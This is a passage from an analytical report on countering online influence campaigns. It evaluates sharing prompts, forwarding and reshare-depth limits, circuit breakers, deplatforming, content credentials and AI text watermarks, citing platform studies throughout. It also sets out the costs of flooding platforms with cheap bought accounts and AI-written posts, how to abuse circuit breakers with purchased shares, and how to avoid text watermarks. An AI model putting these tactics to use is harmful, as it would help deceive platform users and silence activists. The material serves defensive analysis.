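The effect also differed by political side, with retweets falling by about 20% for liberal outlets and 5% for conservative ones. Ershov and Morales considered other explanations, including bots and the content of the tweets, but concluded that conservative users had responded less to the prompt. They found a similar gap in college football, where teams from mostly Republican counties lost fewer retweets than teams from Democratic ones.

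This difference matters for influence campaigns because, with *R* at 0.9, a 20% cut reduces the audience from 10 to 3.6, but a 5% cut reduces it only to 6.9. If Twitter had used the same prompt in 2016, and users had responded as they did in 2020, it would have had the least effect on strong Republicans, who had by far the most Russian posts in their feeds. It would have been more effective against the Iranian persona that posed as an American liberal in 2022.

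The prompt also hurt honest publishers, since news outlets received fewer visits from Twitter while it was in place, and liberal outlets lost the most. An established outlet depends less on shares than a campaign run by new accounts does, because its followers see its posts directly, but an honest newcomer lacks that advantage.

### Asking people to read first

In June 2020 Twitter began asking some users whether they wanted to open an article before retweeting it (Wagner, *Read before you RT*, 2020). According to TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* (2020), people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and the number who opened an article before retweeting it rose by 33%. Twitter said that some of them then decided not to retweet but didn't say how many, so we can't include this prompt in the model. Facebook added a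 similar prompt in 2021.

Prompting people to read an article before they share it could help a campaign that runs fake news sites. More people would visit the sites, and in the DC Weekly experiment, reading an article made people more likely to agree with its claims. The prompt may work better against misleading headlines on real articles. It does nothing about posts without a link, such as videos, cartoons and short comments.

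### Asking people to think about accuracy

An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether a post is true, without telling them the answer. The idea is that most people don't want to share false things but get distracted by whatever else makes a post worth sharing. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 of their group's experiments, in which 26,863 participants saw news headlines and said which ones they would share. Those who had received an accuracy prompt were 10% less willing to share false headlines.

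*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* also reports a 72% improvement in "sharing discernment" across the same 20 experiments. Discernment is the gap between how often people share true headlines and how often they share false ones, and a small gap can grow by a large percentage. If people share 34% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, a 10% cut in false sharing widens the gap from 4 points to 7, an increase of 75%, even though the number of false posts in circulation falls by only a tenth.

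According to the review *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and his colleagues contested the early results in 2021, and the long-term effect is uncertain. Participants in these surveys also knew they were in an experiment and only reported what they intended to share.

Two large field studies measured what people actually shared. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024), Lin, Pennycook and nine co-authors, five of them at Meta, showed users accuracy reminders where they normally see ads.

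The Facebook study covered 33 million American users in early 2023. Over three weeks, users in the treatment group saw an average of 3.2 reminders in place of ordinary advertisements. In the hour after the first reminder, people who had shared misinformation in the previous week were 2.6% less likely to share any than similar people in the control group. The reminder had no effect on the other 93.5% of the sample, mainly because they rarely shared misinformation. Over the full three weeks, there was no detectable effect on either recent sharers of misinformation or other users.

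On Twitter, the researchers targeted users who had recently shared low-quality or conspiratorial material with about three reminders a day, drawn from 50 videos. These users shared 3.7% less of this material than the control group. Only about 60% of the treatment group saw a reminder, and the estimated reduction among those who did was 6.3%. A separate experiment on people who had not recently shared such material found no effect, and the result is not significant when that experiment is pooled with the others.

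The reminders did not significantly change how much other material people shared on either platform, so they seem to have been more selective than Twitter's quote prompt. But the proportion of low-quality posts among everything the Twitter users posted did not change significantly either, which weakens the evidence that the reminders were selective.

Lin and Pennycook argue that small effects can grow as a post spreads, and the branching model supports this. If everyone who might share a post became 2.6% less likely to share it, an *R* of 0.9 would fall to 0.877 and the audience would fall from 10 to 8.1. However, the researchers found the effect only in people who had recently shared misinformation. A platform that targets those people has to identify them, which starts to resemble detection. Lin and Pennycook suggest that platforms could instead show reminders to everyone during elections,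 protests or disasters.

Another limitation of accuracy prompts is that they reduce sharing only when people already doubt what they are about to share. This matters more for influence campaigns than for misinformation in general. A reader who stopped to consider whether the data-centre campaign was right about electricity bills might reasonably have shared its posts, because the campaign was deceptive about something else.

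Labels from fact-checkers have a larger effect. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which warning labels on false headlines reduced people's interest in sharing them by roughly 25%. But platforms can only label claims that someone has checked, while accuracy prompts also cover unchecked claims and work in encrypted messages that the platform can't read.

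### Facebook's warning before a share

Facebook tested a pop-up that appeared when someone tried to share a link about COVID-19. It showed a link to official information and some basic facts about the website, and asked the person to continue or go back. Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) reported in *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* that people abandoned 45.82% of these shares. They pressed "Go back" in only 4.51% of cases and otherwise abandoned the share by clicking outside the window. Some would probably have abandoned the share anyway at the next step.

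In Facebook's comparison with a control group, the pop-up reduced total views by 0.44% and views of posts that fact-checkers had rated false by 5.25%. The larger drop for false posts doesn't prove that people recognised them, because the pop-up appeared only on COVID-19 links. If those links contained more than their share of falsehoods, any obstacle to sharing them would have had the same result. The comparison within health links is more convincing, with all views falling by 1.53% and views of false posts by 12.90%. But only some health links were about COVID-19, so the same problem could remain.

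This is still the best evidence from a real platform that a pop-up can reduce false content more than other content. Twitter's quote prompt, by contrast, contained no information about the post or its source. A pop-up that shows when a site was set up might work especially well against new fake news sites, and a platform can show that date without judging the content.

The pop-up is not purely a denial defence, because it relies on a classifier to identify posts on the topic. This is much easier than finding fake accounts, and the classifier doesn't have to determine whether a post is true or who wrote it. Facebook's classifier identified COVID-19 posts with 98% accuracy.

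### Whether people get used to prompts

Facebook's pop-up became less effective with repetition. Among people who saw it at least ten times, the share of posts they abandoned fell by 25 percentage points between the first and tenth pop-ups, levelling off at around the fifth. These people share more COVID-19 links than most users, so others may react differently.

Survey experiments are more encouraging, but they may be too short to detect prompts losing their effect with repetition. Pennycook and Rand found no significant decline over successive headlines. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* also found no strong evidence of decline, but it probably had too few participants to detect one. The effect on false headlines did seem to shrink in two of its three conditions. The Twitter reminders kept their effect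 over campaigns of 8 to 22 days, which the researchers credit to using 50 different videos. No study has measured the effect of a prompt that users have seen every day for a year.

Platforms also weaken prompts themselves to avoid annoying people. Twitter made its read-first prompt smaller for users who had already seen it once.

It is difficult to say which of these measures are still in place. Twitter's quote prompt ended after eight weeks. Facebook's pop-up also covered posts that fact-checkers had rated false, but that part lost its basis in the United States when Meta stopped working with American fact-checkers in 2025. Twitter, now X, and Facebook are on record as having launched prompts to read an article before sharing it, but it is unclear whether they still show them in their original form. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation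 on Social Media*, complain that platforms disclose too little about how they test and introduce such measures for outsiders to study them.

### Prompts before hostile replies

Twitter also tested a prompt that asked people to reconsider a reply or post that seemed offensive. According to *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), people cancelled 9% of the prompted posts and revised 22%. Only 37% of the revisions made the post less offensive, so about 17% of the prompts led someone to withdraw or soften a post. The group that received prompts also wrote 6% fewer offensive tweets overall, which suggests the effect carried over to later posts. Instagram introduced a similar prompt.

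Nextdoor, a network for neighbours who join with their real names and home addresses, tested hiding content in two randomised trials with 200,000 users in total. In 2022 it hid comments after users had reported them, and in 2023–2024 it used a classifier to hide offensive posts and comments from the news feed. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports that people saw less offensive material but did not behave differently.

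In a harassment campaign, a prompt to reconsider won't stop a script or an operator paid to abuse an activist, but it might discourage some of the real people who join in, and they often make up much of the crowd. A filter that hides abuse helps the target no matter who wrote it, so its failure to change anyone's behaviour matters much less here than it would for a platform hoping to make its users kinder.

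### Friction that teaches

Jahn and colleagues used a simulated social network to test whether friction could also improve what people share. In each round, some simulated users either write a new post or reshare one from their feed. Posts vary in quality and, independently, in how engaging they are. Users normally reshare engaging posts. A friction prompt stops a reshare with probability *f*, and a user who has seen a prompt learns from it with probability *ℓ* and chooses posts by quality the next time.

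Without learning, friction reduced the number of posts but did not improve their average quality. This follows almost directly from the design's assumption that the prompt stops good and bad posts equally often. Ershov and Morales found roughly the same thing on Twitter, which makes the assumption easier to accept.

When *f* was 0.1, prompts stopped only about 5% of all actions, since half of the actions were new posts. Even so, average quality rose by more than a third if every prompted user learned. Raising *f* further did not improve quality and eventually lowered it, because users who had learned to choose better posts could not share them. The link between a post's quality and its popularity remained weak, with a rank correlation of at most 0.139, where 1 is a perfect match.

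The model's assumption that people can learn to recognise quality from a prompt most needs evidence. Jahn and colleagues propose testing it with short quizzes on a platform's rules that users must pass before sharing or liking a post. A Norwegian public broadcaster has already used quizzes about an article to control who could comment on it. The researchers published the proposal again in a 2025 journal article, *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation*, but in November 2025 the University of Copenhagen (2025) still described the field test as the next step. The researchers hoped that a large platform would take part, and planned to use simulated platforms if none did.

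### What friction does to the operator

All of these measures work by changing what real people do, and they put hardly any burden on the operator of a campaign. If a prompt takes five seconds and a troll-farm worker earns $5 an hour, it adds about 0.7 cents to the cost of a post. A script can click through the prompt for almost nothing, and can wait out a delay on hundreds of accounts at once. A quiz would help little more, since a model that can write a campaign's posts can also answer multiple-choice questions about a platform's rules. Restricting what new accounts can do, or capping how many times a post can be shared, slows scripts much more reliably than prompts to reflect.

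Friction can give fake accounts more weight. Suppose a post gets 80 shares from real people and 20 from bots. If a prompt cuts the real shares by a fifth but doesn't affect the bots, 64 real shares remain and the bots' part of the total rises from 20% to nearly 24%. The bots' operator would then have slightly more influence on a ranking system that counts every share equally. Bought likes and shares would also become a little more valuable, because competing posts would have lost some genuine ones. A platform that adds friction therefore has more reason to stop counting engagement from accounts it doesn't trust.

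## Limits on how far and how fast a post can spread

Virality limits cap how many chats a message can go to at once, how many times people can pass a post on, or how quickly it can gain viewers. They apply equally to people, bots and AI agents, so a script that can click through a prompt still can't forward a message to more chats than the app allows. Most of these limits don't require the platform to judge a post's content.

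### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages, so the company can't search them for propaganda, but it can restrict forwarding. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira et al., 2019) describes an original limit of 256 chats at a time and a later one of 20. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) reports that in July 2018 the company began testing a limit of five in India, where people forwarded more than anywhere else, and extended it to all users in January 2019.

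In April 2020 WhatsApp tightened its limits, letting users send messages that had already been forwarded many times to only one chat at a time. It said its earlier limits had cut forwarding worldwide by 25%. Later that month it reported a 70% drop in the number of highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020). Neither figure comes with a control group, and the second covers the first weeks of a pandemic, when people's messaging habits were changing anyway.

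The 70% also counts only messages that WhatsApp recognised as highly forwarded. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups about Brazilian politics. When content that WhatsApp had flagged as "forwarded many times" reappeared, 59% of the copies had no flag. Users could easily get round the limits, so part of the 70% may be messages that kept spreading without the label.

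Melo and colleagues (2019) simulated how limits on forwarding affect the spread of a message. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections, and linked any two groups that shared a member. In the simulation, a message started with one random user, and each person who passed it on could send it to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups. Compared with a limit of 256, a limit of five slowed the message by up to 100 times, so a spread that took an hour could take about four days. But a message that people were very likely to pass on still reached the whole network.

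The branching model from the previous section helps explain why a forwarding limit can slow a message without stopping it. Suppose one viewer in 100 forwards a message, and each forward goes to a group of 200 people who haven't seen it. If everyone who forwards it chooses five groups, *R* is 10. If they choose one group, *R* is 2, so the message spreads much more slowly but keeps growing. *R* would be close to zero only if they forwarded it to individual people instead of groups. In 2022 WABetaInfo, a site that follows WhatsApp's test versions, reported that the company was introducing a limit of one group chat at a time for any message that had already been forwarded, which would still leave *R* at 2 in this example.

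The real limits are also looser than the simulated ones. In the simulation, a user could never send the message to more than five groups. WhatsApp limits only how many chats a user can choose each time they forward a message, so a person or a script can keep sending the same message to more chats.

Delaying a message still helps if people lose interest before it reaches them. About 80% of the images in the groups circulated for no more than two days. In the simulation with a limit of five, a message reached more than half of the users if it stayed interesting for 100 rounds, and nearly all of them if it stayed interesting for 150. Melo and colleagues suggest stopping suspicious content at around round 50, when many people have seen it but few have passed it on. That may not leave much time, because when they used the real intervals between posts in the Indian groups, 60% of users had seen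 the message within 200 minutes.

### Capping the number of hops

A platform that hosts public posts can also limit how many times in a row people pass a post on. If a viewer shares a post, the people who see that share are one hop away from the viewer, and the people who see their shares are two hops away. With a cap of *d* hops, the total audience for each initial viewer is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*^*d* = (*R*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*R* − 1)

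When *R* is 1.5, one initial viewer leads to a total of 4.75 viewers after two hops (1 + 1.5 + 2.25) and about 20.8 after five.

| Longest chain allowed | *R* = 0.5 | *R* = 0.9 | *R* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 1.75 | 2.7 | 4.75 |
| Five hops | 1.97 | 4.7 | 20.8 |
| Ten hops | 2.0 | 6.9 | 171 |
| No cap | 2.0 | 10 | Keeps growing |

A cap on the number of hops a post can travel hardly affects a post that few people share, but it greatly reduces the reach of one that would otherwise go viral. A tighter cap also makes friction less important. Suppose a prompt cuts sharing by 20% and so lowers *R*, the average number of new people each viewer passes the post to, from 1.5 to 1.2. This halves the audience under a five-hop cap (from 20.8 to 9.9) but reduces it by less than a quarter under a two-hop cap (from 4.75 to 3.6).

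The simplest way to enforce a cap is to remove the share button once a post has travelled the permitted number of hops. People can still copy the link or picture into a new post, which takes more effort but restarts the count. A cap on reshares would therefore not have stopped the Facebook pages that grew by reposting material that had already gone viral. TIME reported that Facebook employees traced nearly two-thirds of page-related misinformation to such pages, which accounted for less than a fifth of all page views.

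A gentler version leaves the button in place and shows distant reshares to fewer people. If a ranking system halved the audience of every reshare from the second hop onwards, a post with an *R* of 1.5 would have an effective *R* of 0.75 after the first hop and would reach a total of 7 people per initial viewer. But a post with an *R* of 3 would still keep growing, whereas a two-hop cap would limit it to 13 people per initial viewer.

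Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal document, describes a one-month test of this discount and two other measures in countries the company considered at risk of violence. The test covered 4% of users in most of these countries. For one group, Facebook applied the discount to reshares two or more hops from the original post. For another, it slowed posts that were moving quickly down a chain. For a third, it stopped boosting posts that it expected people further down the chain to share. The staff preferred these measures because the company lacked fact-checkers and reliable classifiers in many of these countries, and because changing how posts spread was easier to defend than judging individual posts. The document announces the test but gives no results. In the comments, one employee asked whether the link between long chains and misinformation held outside the United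 States. A colleague replied that Facebook had already used the discount in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found it reduced inflammatory content.

Leaked Facebook research gives some idea of how selective a limit on reshare depth would be. According to Social Media Today, 38% of views of misinformation in link posts and 65% of views of misinformation in photos came after two reshares, compared with about 20% of views of content from Facebook pages. Blocking all of these views would therefore have removed two to three times as large a share of the misinformation as of ordinary page content. But it would have left most views of misleading links in place, and honest publishers would have lost about a fifth of their views, which is a large loss. Limits might be more selective in India, where people who saw a post through a long chain of reshares were 20 times more likely to encounter misinformation.

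Later research on the 2020 US election is consistent with this. González-Bailón et al., in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, found that misinformation depended far more than other content on long, narrow chains of reshares between users. Facebook was changing its moderation policies during the study, so the pattern may partly reflect what those policies suppressed. Both findings are about false content, but a covert campaign can spread true material.

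### Flooding instead of spreading

A depth cap limits what each post can do, but it doesn't limit the number of posts. If a campaign publishes *n* posts and each has *s* initial viewers, its total number of views is

*n* × *s* × (1 + *R* + … + *R*^*d*)

The cap fixes the last factor, so the total still grows in direct proportion to the number of posts.

Suppose an operator buys 5,000 accounts at thirty cents each, and each account publishes 50 AI-written posts before the platform removes it. The accounts cost $1,500 and the 250,000 posts cost $2,500, for a total of $4,000. The posts are dull, so *R* is 0.1, and each reaches two initial viewers. They get 555,000 views under a two-hop cap and would get about 556,000 without one. At one cent per view, the campaign makes a profit either way, and an operator who wants twice the views can buy twice as many accounts.

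An operator with much better posts loses more from the cap. With an *R* of 1.5 and no cap, a single post might reach half a million people. Under a two-hop cap, each post gets 9.5 views, and the operator needs about 58,000 posts to get as many views as the dull campaign. So the cap mostly prevents the rare viral post that some sponsors are paying for, and has little effect on campaigns that rely on many posts with small audiences.

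Rifà, Vicens and Cozzo (2026), in *Virality detection and control strategies in rumor models*, found a similar pattern in a simulated network. When a rumour was too weak to sustain itself, a second spreader placed far from the first started a separate chain, and the rumour lasted about one and a half times as long. A second spreader next to the first made the rumour die sooner. They measured how long the rumour lasted, not how many people heard it, but the audiences of separate chains should also add up. If accounts are cheap, an operator can start thousands of chains at little cost.

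Flooding becomes expensive when accounts are expensive or short-lived. If the platform removes each account in the example after two posts, the operator spends $1,600 to get about 22,000 views, worth $222. A depth cap therefore works best combined with the measures that raise the cost of accounts.

The number of hops is also a poor measure of how many people see a post, because a single hop can reach a very large audience. The Venezuelan foreign minister was one hop away from Spamouflage's video and had 1.7 million followers. A two-hop cap would have let all of them see it and share it once more.

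### Pausing posts that rise fast

A circuit breaker stops a platform's algorithm from promoting a post or topic that is gaining attention unusually fast. The pause gives staff time to check where the post came from.

The best-known estimate of what such limits could achieve comes from a simulation. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) collected tweets about false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election and divided them into bursts of activity. Their final set had 454 bursts and about 10.5 million posts. For each burst they fitted a model in which every post exposes the author's followers to the story, some of those followers post in turn, and interest fades with time. They then simulated the bursts again with different measures in force.

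A breaker that cut "virality" by 10% four hours into each burst reduced the total number of posts by 45%, compared with 56% for deleting everything on the topic at the same point. But a 10% cut in the model's virality is much more than a 10% cut in views, because the number of new posts depends exponentially on virality. If virality has raised posting to 20 times its baseline rate, a 10% cut in virality lowers that rate to about 15 times baseline, or a quarter fewer posts in the next five minutes. The model applies the cut again at every five-minute step. A platform that showed each post to 10% fewer people should expect a smaller benefit.

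The 45% also assumes that the platform acts on every burst. If it acted on a random one in five, the reduction would be about 9%. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore combined several modest measures. They applied the breaker to 5% of content after two hours, and deleted a fifth of that content two hours later. They added a prompt that made people share 10% less, kept banned accounts off the platform, and removed verified accounts and accounts with over 100,000 followers after three offences. Together these measures reduced posts by 53%, and a stricter version reduced them by 63%. The breaker covered so little content that the prompt and the bans must have produced most of the reduction. The prompt alone reduced posts by 26%.

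That last figure is a check on the simple branching model, which predicts a 47% fall for the same prompt when *R* is 0.9. The simple model probably exaggerates the fall, since it leaves out fading interest and the very large accounts that can restart a story by themselves. The more detailed model simulates posts but not readers, and covers only one platform. It reproduced the number of posts in the data well, but nobody has tested its predictions on a live platform, a test that would have required Twitter's cooperation.

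In the simulation, the breaker applied only to misinformation, so someone had to recognise it first. A denial defence would instead pause any post that spread fast enough. González-Bailón et al. found that misinformation on Facebook spread more slowly than other content, so a threshold based on speed alone might stop breaking news and popular jokes before it stopped most false stories.

Operators could also use a breaker to suppress other people's posts. If 10,000 shares in an hour trigger a pause, an activist's opponent could buy that many fake shares of the activist's post. At the average price the NATO team paid for engagement, this would cost about €25. The breaker would have to ignore engagement from suspicious accounts, or it would give harassment campaigns a cheap way to silence people.

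Rifà and colleagues offer a possible way to tell a bought surge from a real one. In simulated networks of 1,000 people, they either made a rumour more contagious or injected 50 new spreaders from outside. When the rumour became contagious enough to sustain itself, the correlation between the number of spreaders at one moment and the number some time later rose and fell in waves. After an injection, the correlation faded without waves. A platform could look for these patterns using only the times of posts. The researchers tested the method on tweets about the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, where they had no reason to expect a covert campaign, so how well it works against real operators is unknown. It would also miss a campaign whose posts real users had begun to spread, because that spread is real.

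### Emergency measures in 2020 and 2021

Facebook prepared temporary measures, which staff called "break the glass" measures, for the 2020 US election. NPR (2021) reported that they included slowing the growth of political groups and reducing the visibility of posts likely to incite violence. Rosen (2021), then Facebook's vice president of integrity, adds in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the company limited the distribution of live videos its systems linked to the election and automatically removed posts at a lower level of confidence than usual. Only some of these are denial defences, because removing posts on weaker evidence is detection with a looser threshold, which leads to more mistakes.

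Facebook withdrew many of the measures after the vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cited an internal spreadsheet listing as many as 22 that the company had rolled back at some point. This is compatible with Rosen's account that the company turned some off gradually as warning signs faded and left many in place until the inauguration. Fortune (2021) reported that on 6 January 2021, after rioters had broken into the Capitol, managers approved further steps, including a restriction to keep certain videos from going viral quickly.

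Temporary limits depend on someone predicting when they will be needed, a problem that a permanent rule avoids. From late 2019 Facebook phased out models that ranked political posts higher when it expected people to reshare them, and Rosen wrote in October 2021 that the change was still in force. Neither Rosen's account nor the leaked documents contain a controlled test of the emergency measures, and Facebook used so many at once that it would be hard to separate their effects.

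After the January 6th riot, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. The removal tests what happens when a platform cuts the number of people who start sharing chains, although it was not a denial defence, since Twitter chose the accounts. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, followed more than 500,000 active users and found that people who had followed the removed accounts also spread less misinformation. Many other users who spread misinformation left Twitter voluntarily.

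McCabe and colleagues could not say how much of the fall in misinformation the account removals caused, because the riot and the news about it were also changing what people posted. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) compares the periods after two elections. Misinformation on Twitter declined immediately after the 2016 election, but after the 2020 election it stayed fairly high until January, then dropped sharply when the accounts disappeared. Miller and Hendrix also quote the researcher Manoel Ribeiro's point that banned users often move to other platforms, so total misinformation may have fallen less than misinformation on Twitter did.

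The effect may also have faded. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* examined COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in several political communities on Twitter, including the one around right-wing American leaders, which contained the president's account. After the removals, content from that community fell far below what earlier data predicted, but part of the drop later reversed. Removing accounts once doesn't stop new ones from taking their place.

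### What people saw and what they believed

Most of these studies count posts or views. Only one large experiment has measured whether limiting reshares also changes what people think. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, randomly assigned consenting American Facebook users to a feed without reshared posts for three months around the 2020 election. This is stricter than any depth cap because it removes even the first reshare.

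People who went three months without reshares saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less, and clicked on fewer partisan news stories. The researchers detected no effect on their political beliefs or opinions.

The result is weaker evidence about a platform-wide limit than it first appears. The participants' friends still saw reshares, and so did the journalists and politicians the participants followed. If Facebook had removed reshares for everyone, some stories might never have reached the news, an effect that an experiment on individual users can't measure. It is also hard to change anyone's mind in three months in the middle of a presidential campaign, because people hear about politics everywhere.

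How much it matters that limits showed no effect on beliefs depends on what the operator wants. If the aim is to change opinions, a limit may deny the campaign very little, since the Russian posts in 2016 didn't detectably change them either. A content farm earns money from views, whatever the viewers believe, so lower exposure directly reduces its income. An operator trying to make a view look popular also needs people to see the apparent support for it.

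The experiment also found that people who saw no reshares knew less about the news. Friends' reshares had been giving them both reliable and unreliable information.

### Protest footage and emergency warnings

A limit on all posts also slows the ones people urgently need. When WhatsApp introduced its one-chat rule, it acknowledged that many people forward helpful information and that some had used the app to organise public support for health workers.

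A depth cap hurts people without an audience most. Suppose a passer-by films police beating a protester, and the video has 30 initial viewers and an *R* of 1.5. With a two-hop cap about 140 people see it, and with a five-hop cap about 620. A newspaper that posts the same video to 100,000 initial viewers reaches 475,000 people under the two-hop cap. The passer-by's video can still reach a wide audience if one of those 140 people is a journalist. But because the cap ignores content and source, it limits an unknown witness as much as an unknown propagandist.

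Speed limits do the most harm when information loses its value quickly. A two-hour pause hardly matters for a story about voting machines a month before an election, but it could be deadly for a wildfire warning. Facebook's limit on election-related live video would presumably also have slowed genuine footage of trouble at a polling station. A platform could reduce the damage by automatically releasing a paused post if nobody has reviewed it within, say, half an hour. Influence campaign operators could then wait out the pause, but their posts would still lose some momentum.

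Platforms could also exempt some posts from the limits, and each kind of exemption has its own weakness. Exempting emergency services is fairly safe, because they have few accounts and a platform can check them in advance. But they need the exemption least, since they usually have many followers and their warnings reach people without reshares. The exemption also would not cover ordinary people, such as a neighbour who is the first to see a fire.

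Exempting a topic, such as protests or disasters, would help the neighbour. It would also help any campaign that attached its material to the topic, as operators did with the real protest movement in Hong Kong. The platform would need a classifier that works in every language, and Facebook's staff chose limits that ignore content partly because they didn't have one.

A third option is to exempt posts after a person has reviewed them. This works for a video that is about to reach millions, but not for thousands of small posts, and it requires reviewers who know the country. It also gives the platform, and any government that can pressure it, a say in which protest footage goes viral.

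Exempting politicians and news organisations from the limits would be the easiest rule to run, but probably the worst for containing influence campaigns. Campaigns most often break out through influential people with real audiences, and the operations that Anthropic disrupted got their widest genuine reach from state broadcasters. If a platform exempts established accounts, it should exempt only their own posts and keep the limits on what they pass on from strangers.

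## Ranking by source and provenance

When ranking posts, a platform can give each one more or less reach depending on what it knows about the source, just as it can exempt established accounts from a sharing limit. Provenance is checkable information about where a file, account or claim came from.

The provenance of a file is its history, such as which camera or AI model produced a picture and who edited it. The provenance of an account includes its age, country, past conduct and any check on its owner's identity. The provenance of a claim is the chain of sources back to whoever published it first. An account with an excellent history can spread material from an anonymous source, as happened when Jeremy Corbyn presented Secondary Infektion's leaked trade documents. A system that ranked posts only by account provenance would have given him full reach.

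### How a content credential works

The main standard for recording the history of files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. It defines a signed record called a content credential. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, uses a photograph as its example:

1. The camera writes statements about the picture, such as details of the camera itself. It also computes a hash, a short code that would come out differently if someone altered the picture.
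2. The camera signs the statements and the hash with a private key. A certificate ties that key to a known signer, such as the manufacturer. Any organisation that meets C2PA's (2025) requirements can join the list of trusted certificate issuers.
3. The camera embeds the signed record in the file. If the photographer edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds its own signed record and keeps the earlier one.
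4. The viewer's app computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. It then checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on the trusted list. If everything matches, it can show an icon and the picture's history.

The record usually disappears between the third step and the fourth. Some social media sites remove it when a user uploads a file, and a screenshot never contains it. C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the record online and find it again through an invisible watermark or a digital fingerprint of the picture. Watermarks survive more editing than attached records, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), but an attacker who can query the detector may be able to work out how the watermarks are made.

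A valid credential also proves less than an icon suggests. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds that the standard guarantees only that an app can tell whether someone changed the credential, and whether someone changed the file outside certain excluded portions. Neither guarantee concerns truth, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a legitimate signer can sign a misleading statement. A staged scene filmed on a real camera would pass every check, and so would a genuine video of a riot that a campaign presents as footage from another city.

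A missing credential is even weaker evidence, because most honest pictures don't have one. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and says it does not want a two-tier system in which such media count as less trustworthy. A platform that ranked pictures by credentials would create that system.

Some of the most valuable witnesses have the most reason to avoid credentials. The core C2PA standard does not require a creator's name, but extensions can add it. Masnick describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA, and she entered her name, email and country when she installed it. She might reveal her identity by sharing the footage, even though she used no AI.

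### Watermarks in text

Most campaign posts are text, so they can't carry a camera's record of their origin. AI companies have started putting statistical watermarks in the words instead, largely because of EU law. The EU has required new generative AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026, and older systems since 2 December. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

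A language model often has several equally good words to choose from, such as "grey" and "overcast", and normally picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's choice now depends on a secret key and the few words before it. Readers don't notice a difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

The check is reliable only when a passage contains many word choices. Suppose, for simplicity, that the key favours one of two words each time, and that watermarked text contains the favoured word 70% of the time and other text 50% of the time. A watermarked passage with 100 such choices should contain about 70 favoured words, and unmarked text would reach that number about once in 25,000 passages. A watermarked post with 10 choices should contain about 7, but unmarked text gets at least that many 17% of the time,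 so a platform that acted on this result would penalise about one honest author in six.

Watermarks are harder to check in short text, and they can also lower its quality. According to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), one of the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content says that watermarking lowers quality only below 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The comments in the data-centre campaign would have been well below that length.

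Even a reliable watermark would show only that one company's model had processed the text. Someone who asks Claude to translate their own post gets a marked post, while an operator can avoid the mark by running a downloaded model without a watermark. Social media platforms would also need access to the detector before they could use the mark in ranking. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers among those offered access, but doesn't mention platforms.

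Other companies mark their output less consistently. About 190 organisations had signed the EU code by the end of July, but OpenAI's watermarks are mostly for images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). OpenAI had dropped an earlier plan to watermark text after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it did, according to Search Engine Journal. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

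### How many labels reach the viewer

Pictures and videos are easier to mark, so they are a better test of whether platforms use the information they receive. In a 2025 test by the *Washington Post*, summarised by the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the content credential on an AI-generated video, and only YouTube displayed any notice, in a description that viewers had to open. In an audit the same year, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

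Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, then explained that so many labels were still missing because each platform reads only some of the formats in use. Google and OpenAI attach different versions of C2PA records, while Meta uses an older, simpler tag.

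| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | What the platform recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA records from Google and OpenAI, but not Meta's tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's C2PA records and Meta's tag, but not Google's records |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's content, but not Meta's tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's tag |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Some of Meta's tags, but apparently no C2PA records |

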